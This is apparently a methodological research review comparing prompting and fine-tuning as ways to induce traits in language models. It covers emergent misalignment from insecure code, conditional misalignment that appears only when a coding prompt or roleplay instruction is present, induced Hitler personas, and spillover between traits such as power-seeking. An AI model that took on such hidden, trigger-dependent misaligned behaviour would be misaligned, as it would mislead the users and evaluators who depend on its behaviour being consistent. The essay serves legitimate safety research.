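Across all 24 traits and three models, the traits that moved most after neutral training also tended to move most when the researchers were teaching something else, with a correlation of 0.46. In Qwen3.5-9B, the drift was towards the base model, the version before its developers trained it as an assistant. Drift had a correlation of 0.88 with the difference between the base and assistant versions, compared with 0.43 for the change after neutral training. Hunter and colleagues suggest that almost any fine-tuning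 may undo some of the assistant training.

If fine-tuning makes a model less attentive to the user's interests, the model might well give more reckless advice about ladders, even if no recklessness has spread from medicine. The prompted model can't have drifted in this way because its weights are unchanged. A comparison at equal strength would therefore count the effect of the drift as extra spread from fine-tuning.

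The natural control is a model fine-tuned on neutral examples with the same number of steps and the same learning rate. The reckless and neutral answers should also be written by the same model, because otherwise part of the difference between the trained models could come from the models that wrote the answers. In an earlier version of the study, Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary answers from three other models. Its traits moved towards those of the model that wrote the answers, with a correlation of 0.90 for Qwen3-8B and 0.71 for GPT-4.1-mini, but for Nemotron the correlation was 0.38, no better than chance.

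Subtracting the changes seen after neutral training probably removes too little, since in the table above they are only about a fifth to a third as large as the drift. Subtracting the drift instead might remove too much, because traits such as narcissism and power-seeking may share real effects. Researchers can report both corrections and treat them as rough limits.

Prompts need a control too, since a page of text may change a model's answers whatever it contains. In their experiments with historical characters, Sturgeon and colleagues replaced the biographical facts with neutral ones of the same length and chat format, such as a question and answer about Antarctica. They also tried shuffled facts from several characters. Neither control reproduced the internal effect they had found with the real biographies. For reckless medical advice, the equivalent of the neutral facts is a prompt with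 the same number of question-and-answer pairs on a topic such as geography, with answers of the same length.

Suppose that both models have a strength of 90%, and that the trait's spread is 40% in the fine-tuned model and 34% in the prompted one. Fine-tuning seems to spread the trait 6 points further. But if the controls give 8% reckless answers outside medicine after neutral training and 2% with the neutral prompt, each method has added 32 points to its own control, and the gap disappears. Subtracting the controls assumes that the effects of drift and of the trait add up, which may be only roughly true, so the uncorrected figures belong in the report as well.

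### What the model reads before the question

Only the prompted model has a page of reckless answers in its context before each question about ladders. This difference can distort the comparison because a trait produced by fine-tuning sometimes appears mainly when the test resembles the training data.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) give several examples in *Conditional misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, then asked the usual eight questions about wishes, dinner parties and ruling the world. They asked each question on its own and after a system prompt that told the model to format its answer as a Python string. This prompt doesn't ask for anything harmful, but it resembles the coding tasks in the training data.

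| Model and share of insecure code | Misaligned answers, question alone | Misaligned answers, with the coding prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

With the coding prompt, the answers were misaligned on subjects unrelated to code. Someone who asked the questions only without that prompt would conclude that the trait had hardly spread.

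The topic of a question can have the same effect as its format. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe dishes without fish. None of the model's answers were misaligned when a user complained of being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% were when the complaint was about a fishing trip.

The effect also occurs without mixed data. In the original experiment on GPT-4o, where all the training examples were insecure code, misaligned answers rose from 20% to 65% when the questions evoked a coding context. But the effect does not always appear. When the training prompts asked for insecure code for teaching purposes, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to 7.1% of questions with a similar teaching prompt and almost none without it. GPT-4o stayed below 0.5% with or without the prompt.

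Dubiński and colleagues think that a model can reduce its training error by changing how it behaves in general or only when certain features are present. Concurrent work they cite calls the second process conditionalization. Mixing in ordinary data discourages the general change, because a model that misbehaved everywhere would get the ordinary examples wrong, but it doesn't discourage a change that applies only to code.

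Even when a prompted and a fine-tuned model are matched on strength, the usual test favours the conclusion that prompting spreads the trait further. The questions that measure strength come from the training task, so they contain the features that bring out the trait, while the questions that measure spread lack those features. A fine-tuned model may therefore show the trait at full strength in the first test and very little of it in the second. The prompted model has its examples in its prompt during both tests.

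Dubiński and colleagues point out that Kaczér and colleagues used a form of data mixing to limit spread when they added safe examples to bad medical advice, so the examples may have hidden misalignment on general questions instead of removing it. Asking the general questions again in a medical setting would help show which happened.

Training under a fixed system prompt can tie a trait to that prompt even more tightly. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on biographical facts about Hitler, with a formatting instruction that normally brings out the persona. When trained without a system prompt, the models said their name was Hitler 31% of the time when the instruction was present. They then trained other models under the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of these models almost never gave the name without the system prompt, but gave it nearly every time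 when the prompt was restored. Some also gave it after "Never adopt any unexpected characters", so a researcher can't tell from a prompt's meaning whether it will bring out the trait.

A prompted trait can also be conditional. Berczi and colleagues filled a context with equal numbers of tagged facts about Hitler and untagged ordinary statements by an AI. Llama identified as Hitler almost every time when the new question had tags, and stayed closer to its normal behavior when it did not. When the researchers moved the tags to the ordinary statements, the pattern reversed.

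The best remedy is to test every model in several contexts. The grid below combines three sets of weights with four kinds of text before the unrelated question, and each cell shows what that combination would measure.

| Text before the question | Original model | After neutral training | After training on reckless medical advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The starting point | The effect of training in general | The usual test of a fine-tuned model |
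| Neutral examples | The effect of a long context | The same, after training | The fine-tuned model with as much to read as the prompted one |
| Wording from the training data, without reckless answers | Whether this wording brings out the trait by itself | The same check after training | The part of the trait tied to the training context |
| Reckless medical examples | The usual test of a prompted model | Whether training changes the effect of the prompt | Both methods together |

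A sensible main comparison is between the prompted model from the bottom row and the fine-tuned model with neutral examples, because both then have a page of questions and answers in the same format in context. The researcher should also match the trait's strength in the two models with these pages in context, since the neutral page may weaken the trait on medical questions. The neutral examples should not mention caution or risk, because examples that contradict a fine-tuned trait can change its strength.

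The column for the original model is essential when the added text could cause the trait directly. A system prompt such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" would make many models misbehave without fine-tuning. Dubiński and colleagues found stronger evidence that training caused the trait by using harmless prompts, such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". These prompts brought out misaligned answers in models trained on insecure code under the "evil assistant" prompt, but not in the original model or in models trained on secure code.

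Which method spreads the trait further may vary across the grid. Prompting might spread it further on unrelated questions in plain wording, while fine-tuning might spread it further when the wording resembles the training data. To assess a deployed product, the researcher would weight the contexts by how often users create them. If the question is about mechanisms, the difference between contexts is itself a finding, and averaging would hide it.

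### Is the prompted model playing a role?

One reader of Berczi and colleagues' post saw Llama remark on the profile formed by the facts about Hitler. The reader took this as a sign that the model was following an implied instruction to play a part, and became much more doubtful about what the experiments show.

Berczi and colleagues largely agreed, replying that they had seen the same behaviour and that inducing a persona with in-context examples "is largely role-play". But they argued that the model still takes on a persona, because many models then show the character's typical behaviour, as they do after fine-tuning. The difference may be only whether the model is "aware" of playing a character. Their early experiments suggested that fine-tuned personas are usually more fully "realized", a term they take from the philosopher David Chalmers. They also noted that some answers from prompted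 models show awareness of the imitation, in the first or the third person, while others show none.

The measured spread is real even if the objection is right. A user who follows a prompted model's reckless advice about ladders may fall, whatever the model was doing internally. But the objection affects what the result predicts. A model that plays a part because the user seems to want it may stop when the user clearly wants something else. A researcher can test this by adding a sentence to each question, such as one saying that the user is about to climb the ladder and needs accurate advice. If this reduces the prompted model's recklessness much more than the fine-tuned model's, part of the prompted model's spread depended on the test looking like a game.

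Sturgeon and colleagues used two tests. In one, they put a false claim into the model's own earlier answer, replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and recorded whether the model stood by the claim. In the other, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. For the historical characters, the claims were false beliefs from the characters' times, such as that light travels through an invisible substance called the ether.

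Ordinary fine-tuning was surprisingly bad at instilling a persona firmly. Llama 3.3 70B models that almost always identified as their character stood by its false beliefs only 14.2% of the time and reasoned consistently from them 34.5% of the time. They often withdrew the claim while continuing to speak in character. The rates were higher than with prompting, so Berczi and colleagues may be right that the two methods differ in degree. But the fine-tuned models also seem to have been mostly playing a role, so a trait isn't necessarily deeply held just because it came from training.

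### Equal behaviour with different internal changes

Sturgeon and colleagues also used truth probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations and estimate whether the model represents a statement as true. They trained the probes on ordinary factual statements and scaled them so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. The table compares three kinds of fine-tuning on Llama 3.3 70B. Open Character Training is a longer procedure that first trains the model to prefer in-character answers and then trains it on the character's descriptions of itself.

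| Fine-tuning | Stands by false claims | Reasons from them | Rise in truth score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on 300 in-character answers | 14.2% | 34.5% | 0.05 |
| Open Character Training | 62.3% | 70.1% | 0.12 |
| On harmful examples, causing emergent misalignment | 56% | 82% | 0.28 |

The models in the bottom two rows stood by false claims about equally often, but the truth score rose more than twice as much in the misaligned one. So similar behaviour can accompany quite different internal changes. The comparison isn't exact because the character models defended outdated beliefs, while the claims for the misaligned model covered a wider range, and the 0.28 is for claims that deny or excuse historical atrocities. The misaligned models still changed more when the researchers gave character models the same recipe and number of examples, so a larger training budget does not explain the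 difference.

The same study found more similarity than difference between prompting and ordinary fine-tuning. With both, the probe gave more favourable scores to false beliefs the character would have held than to false beliefs the character would have rejected. The gap was 0.86 with a system prompt and 0.93 with fine-tuning, on the probe's original scale. But the fine-tuned models were also given the character's system prompt during this test, so some or most of their gap may have come from the prompt. Sturgeon and colleagues did not try to cause emergent misalignment with a prompt, the case that would matter most for reckless advice.

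There is also evidence that prompts and training change a model by different routes. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, compared each model's internal state with and without an adaptation, on the same inputs. They split the change into two parts,

change for input x = average change over all inputs + remainder for x.

If an adaptation shifts a model's internal state in the same direction for every input, the average change across inputs accounts for most of the total change. In 18 models adapted with LoRA to 17 tasks, the average accounted for 83% of the mean squared size of the change. Keeping only the part of LoRA's change that was shared across inputs preserved 85% of the improvement on those tasks. Full fine-tuning produced a similar pattern of internal changes.

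In-context examples relied more than LoRA on changes that varied with the input, and their average change was almost at right angles to LoRA's. Gröger and colleagues conclude that examples in a prompt reach similar behaviour by a different route. This counts against the simplest version of the idea that prompting and fine-tuning act on a single belief state, but does not rule it out, because the two kinds of change became more alike in the later layers, and different routes could still lead to the same internal quantity. The tasks included answering factual questions and writing in a given language, so the results may not hold for harmful traits.

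If they do hold, they suggest why spread might differ at equal strength. A change that is the same for every input would affect a question about ladders as much as one about medicine, while a change that depends on the input might be strong for questions that resemble the examples and weak for others. By this reasoning, fine-tuning should spread a trait further. But the models of Dubiński and colleagues show that fine-tuning can also produce a trait that depends heavily on context, so the argument is only a reason to run the experiment.

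Internal measurements need the same controls as behavioural ones. In an earlier version of their study, Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned 24 copies of a small Qwen model on different traits and measured how the activations had moved on neutral prompts. In all 276 pairs, the activations had moved in partly the same direction, even when the traits were opposites. This shared movement made up about half the length of each change. Comparing a model trained to be reckless with the original would therefore mix the trait with the effects of training in general, so a model given neutral training is a better reference. Context also matters, because a trait tied to a cue may not show up in the activations when the cue is absent.

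These differences should change a comparison of spread only if the internal measure predicts behaviour that the strength test misses. It did so to some extent for the fine-tuned historical characters. They defended statements with a truth score one standard deviation below the average about 7% of the time, and those one standard deviation above it about 27% of the time. The correlation was only 0.21, so a researcher who can't do both will probably learn more from testing the models in more contexts than from adding a probe.

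## Checking published comparisons of prompting and fine-tuning

Researchers often compare prompting and fine-tuning for some purpose other than measuring spread at equal strength. Readers then have to work out for themselves how much of a reported difference could come from unequal strength. Six questions help with this:

- Does the paper report the strength of both models on new questions from the training task?
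- Do the strengths of the two methods overlap, and did each method run at more than one dose?
- Did the same judge score both models, with the same rubric and sampling settings?
- How many examples, and how much searching and tuning, did each method get?
- Did each method have a control, such as training on neutral examples or a prompt of neutral text?
- Outside the training task, did the researchers measure the same trait or other traits?

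A paper can be useful even if it fails one of these checks. For example, a comparison of eight examples in a prompt with fifty in a training set may show whether a quick test with a prompt predicts what training will do, even though it can't show which method spreads a trait further at equal strength.

### A null result with in-context examples

*Emergent Misalignment*, the conference paper by Betley, Tan and colleagues on the insecure-code experiments, reports in a single line that they could not reproduce emergent misalignment with in-context learning. The line does not give the number of examples in the prompt or the rate at which the prompted model wrote insecure code.

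To interpret the comparison, we need to know how often the prompted model wrote insecure code. The fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote insecure code over 80% of the time and gave misaligned answers to about 20% of unrelated questions. If the prompted model also wrote insecure code 80% of the time but never gave a misaligned answer, that would be strong evidence that fine-tuning spreads the behaviour further than prompting does at equal strength. If the prompted model still mostly wrote secure code, the prompt had taught it little, so there was little behaviour that could spread to unrelated questions.

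Even a prompt that has some effect could look like a failure in a small test. Suppose both methods follow the same line on the probit scale, with the running example's slope of 0.57, and the line passes through the fine-tuned model's 80% and 20%. A prompted model would then behave as follows.

| Prompted model's rate of insecure code | Expected rate of misaligned answers | Chance of finding none in 100 independent answers |
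|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2% | 30% |
| 10% | 2.0% | 13% |
| 30% | 5.3% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 9.3% | under 0.01% |

Unequal strength could therefore explain the null result if the prompted model wrote insecure code 10% of the time, but would be unlikely to if it did so half the time. With 1,000 independent answers, even the 5% prompt would almost certainly produce some misaligned ones. These figures are only illustrative, because the slope comes from an invented example about a different behaviour.

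The amount of data could also explain the null result. Betley and colleagues found that emergent misalignment grew with the number of training examples but not with more passes through the same examples. Their training set had 6,000 examples, and a prompt probably held far fewer. A simple control is to fine-tune a model on only the examples in the prompt. If that model also stayed aligned, the small number of examples would be enough to explain the null result.

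The layout of the prompt may matter as well. Base models that Betley and colleagues trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 58.2% of the time when the conversation labelled the speakers "User" and "Assistant", but 5.6% when the labels were "User_1" and "User_2". For base models trained on secure code, the rates were 2.6% and 1.6%. If changing the labels can alter a trained model's rate tenfold, testing one layout of in-context examples is not enough to rule out an effect of prompting.

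The null result also comes from insecure code, which may be an unfavourable choice. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on the same content written either as advice or as code, and the code format reduced emergent misalignment by 52.5% on average. In-context examples may likewise cause more misalignment when they are written as advice. Liu and colleagues' eight harmful answers made a Gemini model misbehave on unrelated questions, and the in-context persona experiments lowered alignment too. Judging by its title, a paper by Afonin and others, which Li and colleagues cite, also found that narrow in-context examples can produce broadly misaligned models. The null result therefore doesn't hold for prompting in general.

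Whatever the explanation, anyone who had used these prompts to screen the dataset would have seen no warning, as with the old bird names.

### Spillover between 24 traits

Hunter and colleagues give much more information about each run. For each of 24 traits, from sycophancy and power-seeking to caring about animals, they prepared 50 training questions and at least 100 test questions. Every question had one answer that shows the trait strongly and one that shows it weakly. They rewrote or replaced any question whose two answers also differed clearly in more than one other trait. A judge first decided whether a response gave any evidence about the trait, then scored the response from 0 to 100.

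They tried to increase each trait with four methods, making one run for every combination of trait, method and model.

| Method | What the model received | Models | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | An instruction to show the trait | Qwen3.5-9B, Nemotron-3-Super-120B | 2 of 48 (4%) |
| In-context examples | Eight questions with answers that show the trait | Qwen3.5-9B and its base version | 8 of 48 (17%) |
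| Fine-tuning | Fifty such questions and answers | All three | 10 of 72 (14%) |
| Reinforcement learning | The judge's score for the trait as a reward | All three | 4 of 72 (6%) |

A run failed if it moved its own trait by less than 0.2 units in the intended direction. One unit is roughly one standard deviation of the judge's scores.

Hunter and colleagues measured strength for every run on new questions with the same judge, which most comparisons don't do. But this measure favors reinforcement learning, because that judge also supplied its reward. A model trained this way can learn what one judge scores highly without showing much more of the trait. A second judge largely agreed with the first on 1,200 randomly chosen responses (rank correlation 0.92), but that sample mixed all the methods, so it doesn't show how well the judges agreed on the reinforcement learning responses alone.

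The Qwen models were fine-tuned for only one pass over 50 examples, which is about seven training steps in batches of eight. Nemotron received three passes because one had no measurable effect. Results from such light fine-tuning may not carry over to models trained on thousands of examples. The system prompts also seem to be the ones used to generate the answers in the training set. If so, the fine-tuned models were partly learning to imitate a model that had read the same prompt, which would make the two methods look more alike than they would with training data from elsewhere.

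The study has neutral training as a control for fine-tuning, but no matching control for the prompts.

Its main limitation for studying spread is that it measures other traits, instead of the same trait on other tasks. For example, Hunter and colleagues found that compliance with harmful requests rose by 0.84 units after they fine-tuned models to be cooperative, but they did not test whether the models were also more cooperative in tasks unlike the training questions. A method could make a model cooperative in every kind of task without changing its other traits, which would be wide spread without spillover, or it could make the model cooperative only on questions like the training ones but also ruder everywhere.

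### Spillover plotted against strength

One of Hunter and colleagues' plots resembles a strength–spread plot, with spillover in place of spread. The horizontal axis shows how far a run moved the taught trait, and the vertical axis shows the average size of the changes in the other traits. The plot includes 237 successful runs, 21 of which lowered a trait instead of raising it. The median ratio of the two quantities is 0.27, and their rank correlation is 0.45.

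The median ratio is also between 0.20 and 0.31 within every method, so no method stands out as having far more spillover for its strength. That comparison assumes that spillover is proportional to strength. It also counts chance errors as effects, because it averages the size of changes regardless of their direction. With 100 test questions and individual scores that vary by about one unit, the chance error in a trait's change is about 0.14 units, and the average size of such errors is about 0.11. A run that moved its own trait by 0.3 units would then have a ratio of nearly 0.4 even if it had affected no other trait.

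Dropping the failed runs doesn't make the remaining ones equal in strength, because the cut-off of 0.2 units is only a minimum. A system prompt that moves a trait by 3 units and in-context examples that move it by 0.3 would both pass. If each had the median ratio of 0.27, the system prompt would change the other traits by about 0.8 units and the in-context examples by about 0.08. System prompts would seem to cause ten times as much spillover, although the ratio is the same.

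A matched comparison would need prompted and fine-tuned runs that moved the same trait by about the same amount. With only one dose of each method, such pairs can arise only by chance. Hunter and colleagues have released their data, so a reader could look for traits where this happened.

### How well one method predicts another

Hunter and colleagues mainly wanted to predict the spillover from fine-tuning. Across all combinations of a taught trait, another trait and a model, they calculated the rank correlation between the actual change after fine-tuning and various predictions of it.

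A rank correlation is hard to picture, but it can be translated into the chance that a prediction puts two randomly chosen changes in the right order. If the changes and the predictions follow a joint bell curve and their rank correlation is ρ, this chance is

1/2 + arcsin(2 sin(πρ/6)) / π.

Guessing gives 50%.

| What predicts the spillover from fine-tuning | Rank correlation | Chance of the right order |
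|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning other models on the same trait | 0.71 | 76% |
| In-context examples, on the base model | 0.67 | 74% |
| System prompts | 0.58 | 70% |
| The average effect of fine-tuning the same model on other traits | 0.58 | 70% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.42 | 64% |
| The best forecast by Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.35 | 62% |
| Neutral training | 0.34 | 62% |
| The models' forecasts about themselves | 0.24 | 58% |
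| In-context examples, on the instruction-tuned model | 0.16 | 55% |

As a predictor, a system prompt was clearly better than guessing, but no better than the average effect of fine-tuning on other traits, which doesn't depend on the trait in question. Computing that average requires many training runs. The two predictors may also succeed for different reasons, since the average reflects what almost any fine-tuning does to the model, while a system prompt may reflect more of what is specific to the trait. We can't tell from the correlations alone whether this is so.

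System prompts predicted training better than in-context examples did (0.58 versus 0.16), but part of that gap may be a difference between models. The 0.58 combines Qwen3.5-9B with Nemotron, whereas in-context examples were tested only on Qwen3.5-9B and its base version.

### SteerScope

Yang and colleagues created SteerScope, a benchmark that compares 23 ways of changing a model's behaviour. Most of them alter the model's internal activations, but the others include LoRA, full fine-tuning and two kinds of prompt. The benchmark uses 500 concepts from a catalogue of features inside Gemma 2 models, rather than traits such as sycophancy. A method succeeds if the model works the concept into its answers to ordinary requests. GPT-4o-mini scores these answers from 0 to 2.

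For most methods, Yang and colleagues varied the strength of the intervention and drew a curve of side effects against concept expression. A comparison at equal strength needs this kind of curve. But they tested the prompts, LoRA and full fine-tuning at only one setting each, so each appears as a single point.

The table below gives their results on English requests and the same requests in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. All figures are changes from the unmodified model on a scale from 0 to 2. Another language model composed the written prompt for each concept, while the fixed instruction uses the same wording every time.

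| Model and method | Gain in concept, English | Loss of relevance, English | Loss of fluency, English | Gain in concept, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, written prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 1.03 |
| Gemma-2-2B, fixed instruction | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.87 |
| Gemma-2-2B, LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 1.12 |
| Gemma-2-2B, full fine-tuning | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.88 |
| Gemma-2-9B, written prompt | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.08 |
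| Gemma-2-9B, fixed instruction | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 | 1.46 |
| Gemma-2-9B, LoRA | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.99 |
| Gemma-2-9B, full fine-tuning | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.75 |

On the larger model, the written prompt produced more of the concept in English than either kind of fine-tuning, yet reduced relevance and fluency less. Unequal strength therefore can't explain the prompt's smaller side effects. Among the methods with adjustable strength, side effects generally grew as the concept became stronger. If the same is true of LoRA and full fine-tuning, strengthening them to match the prompt would have increased the difference in side effects.

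On the smaller model, LoRA produced more of the concept than the written prompt but also reduced relevance more. The extra loss might result from the extra strength, or LoRA might reduce relevance more than prompting even at equal strength. We can't tell which from only one data point for each method.

The choice of prompt can also reverse the result. On the smaller model, LoRA reduced relevance as much as the fixed instruction did but produced considerably more of the concept, so LoRA looks better than prompting if the fixed instruction represents prompting. But that instruction requires the model to include the concept even when it has nothing to do with the question, so some of the lost relevance comes from the model following the instruction.

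The results for full fine-tuning are the least certain in the table. Yang and colleagues ran it on only 20 concepts to save computation, and its figures come from 13 concepts on the smaller model and 15 on the larger one, while the other rows use 50.

On the larger model, the comparison between prompting and LoRA also depends heavily on the amount of training data. LoRA raised a combined score for concept, relevance and fluency by 0.69 with 144 labelled examples per concept. With 24 examples, the gain was only 0.09, although that test used somewhat different settings. The written prompt, which needs only a description of the concept, raised the score by more than 1 in both tests.

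The full list of eleven side-effect measures covers relevance, fluency, language understanding, knowledge, mathematics, following precise instructions, truthfulness, two kinds of social bias, compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones. Yang and colleagues weighted these measures in a million random ways. In over 99.8% of the weightings, on both models, no other method had both a stronger effect and smaller side effects than the written prompt. When they favoured weightings that concentrate on a few measures, the share fell to 89% on the smaller model and 92% on the larger one.

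This is good evidence about the side effects of each method, but most of the measures are of lost quality, ability or safety, rather than the spread of a trait. If a model that keeps mentioning the sea gets worse at mathematics, that doesn't show that it also mentions the sea in its mathematics answers.

The benchmark's results in other languages are its closest measure of spread, since they test the same concept on less familiar inputs. Yang and colleagues summarise them with a retention score, which divides the combined gain in the other languages by the gain in English. On the smaller model, the written prompt retained 100%, LoRA 92% and full fine-tuning 68%. LoRA's shortfall came from relevance and fluency, as the concept itself was slightly stronger in the other languages than in English. Only full fine-tuning lost some of the concept, and it did so on both models. However, translation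 doesn't change what is being requested, so this is a much milder test than moving from medicine to home repairs.

### Does misalignment appear in the same places?

Li and colleagues compared prompting and fine-tuning more directly by testing which requests bring out misaligned answers. They fine-tuned four models on insecure code and gave them 2,000 requests from a public chatbot site. They measured how far each request was from the insecure-code training data in the original model's internal activations, and a judge scored how evil each answer was from 0 to 100. They repeated this with the original models, given either a system prompt telling them to be evil or eight examples of evil answers.

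| | Average correlation between distance and evil score | Average evil score |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on insecure code | −0.75 | 27.7 |
| Evil system prompt | −0.08 | 49.9 |
| Eight evil answers in the prompt | +0.43 | 17.5 |

The fine-tuned models gave more evil answers to requests that were closer to their training data. The prompted models showed no such pattern on average. Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment isn't a model adopting a general evil persona.

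The comparison is weak evidence for that conclusion because the prompts contained no insecure code. Li and colleagues wrote the eight examples as evil answers to the usual eight general questions. There is no reason to expect a model given those answers to behave worse on requests that resemble code. A fairer test would put the insecure code in the prompt, or measure each request's distance from the eight examples.

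The correlation under the system prompt also varied widely between models, which the average doesn't show. It was −0.66 for Olmo, slightly stronger than after fine-tuning, and +0.69 for Gemma. The three methods differed in how evil they made the models overall, and Li and colleagues give no rates of insecure code for any of them. But in this comparison, the methods' unequal strength is a smaller problem than their different content.

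### Is prompting a usable proxy for training?

Researchers disagree about whether they can use prompts to predict the effects of training, and these comparisons are part of the evidence. If prompts work for this, researchers could screen hundreds of datasets or traits without training a model on each.

Hunter and colleagues describe system prompts as a low-compute proxy for fine-tuning, based on the 0.58 correlation. In-context examples did even better on their base model. Berczi and colleagues also recommend prompts for this kind of work.

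Others think prompts are a poor proxy for fine-tuning. In-context examples of insecure code did not predict emergent misalignment. They were also nearly useless for predicting spillover in an instruction-tuned model, the kind most people want to know about. Gröger and colleagues found that in-context examples work in a way that depends more on the input, which may be why.

Unequal strength could explain all of the insecure-code result if the prompted model rarely wrote insecure code. It is less clear how much unequal strength explains of the drop from 0.67 to 0.16 in the spillover study. If in-context examples had been half as strong as fine-tuning for every trait, the rank correlation would not have changed, because halving all the predictions keeps their order. A difference in strength affects the correlation only if it varies from trait to trait. For example, in-context examples might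 teach spitefulness strongly and honesty weakly, while fine-tuning does the reverse. The largest changes would then come from different traits, and the correlation would fall even if each trait had the same pattern of spillover under both methods.

Very weak runs could also lower the correlation by producing mostly noise. This probably isn't the main explanation, because the spillover from in-context examples correlated at 0.54 between the instruction-tuned model and the base model, which suggests a repeatable pattern. That pattern resembled the one from fine-tuning in only one of the two models.

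A reader could test the role of strength with the published data by calculating a separate correlation for each taught trait. Within one trait, every change comes from the same pair of runs, so the strength of those runs has little effect on the order of the changes. If these correlations were much higher than 0.16, uneven strength would explain much of the low overall correlation. If they were just as low, the two methods would be changing different things.

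There is some reason to expect a real difference, because a few examples in a prompt may not cause the drift towards the base version that fine-tuning did. Consistent with this, the two methods agreed well on the base model, which had no assistant training to undo. But system prompts don't change the weights either, and they predicted fine-tuning fairly well on instruction-tuned models, so the drift can't fully explain the difference.

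The two sides also disagree partly because they want to use a proxy for different purposes. A system prompt that ranks two changes correctly 70% of the time is useful for deciding which of 24 traits to examine first, but it is a weak basis for declaring a dataset safe. Misalignment in the prompted model is a good reason to examine the dataset more closely, but its absence is only weak evidence of safety, especially if the researcher hasn't checked how strongly the prompt induced the behaviour on the training task.

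Correcting for strength might make weak prompts more useful for predicting how far a trait would spread after fine-tuning. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest using their fitted lines to estimate the spread in a new fine-tuned model. If prompted models fall on the same line as fine-tuned ones, a prompt that reaches only 60% on the training task, where fine-tuning would reach 90%, still gives a valid point on that line, and a researcher with a few such points could extend it to 90%. If prompted models fall on a different line, the prediction would be wrong even with a perfect correction for strength.
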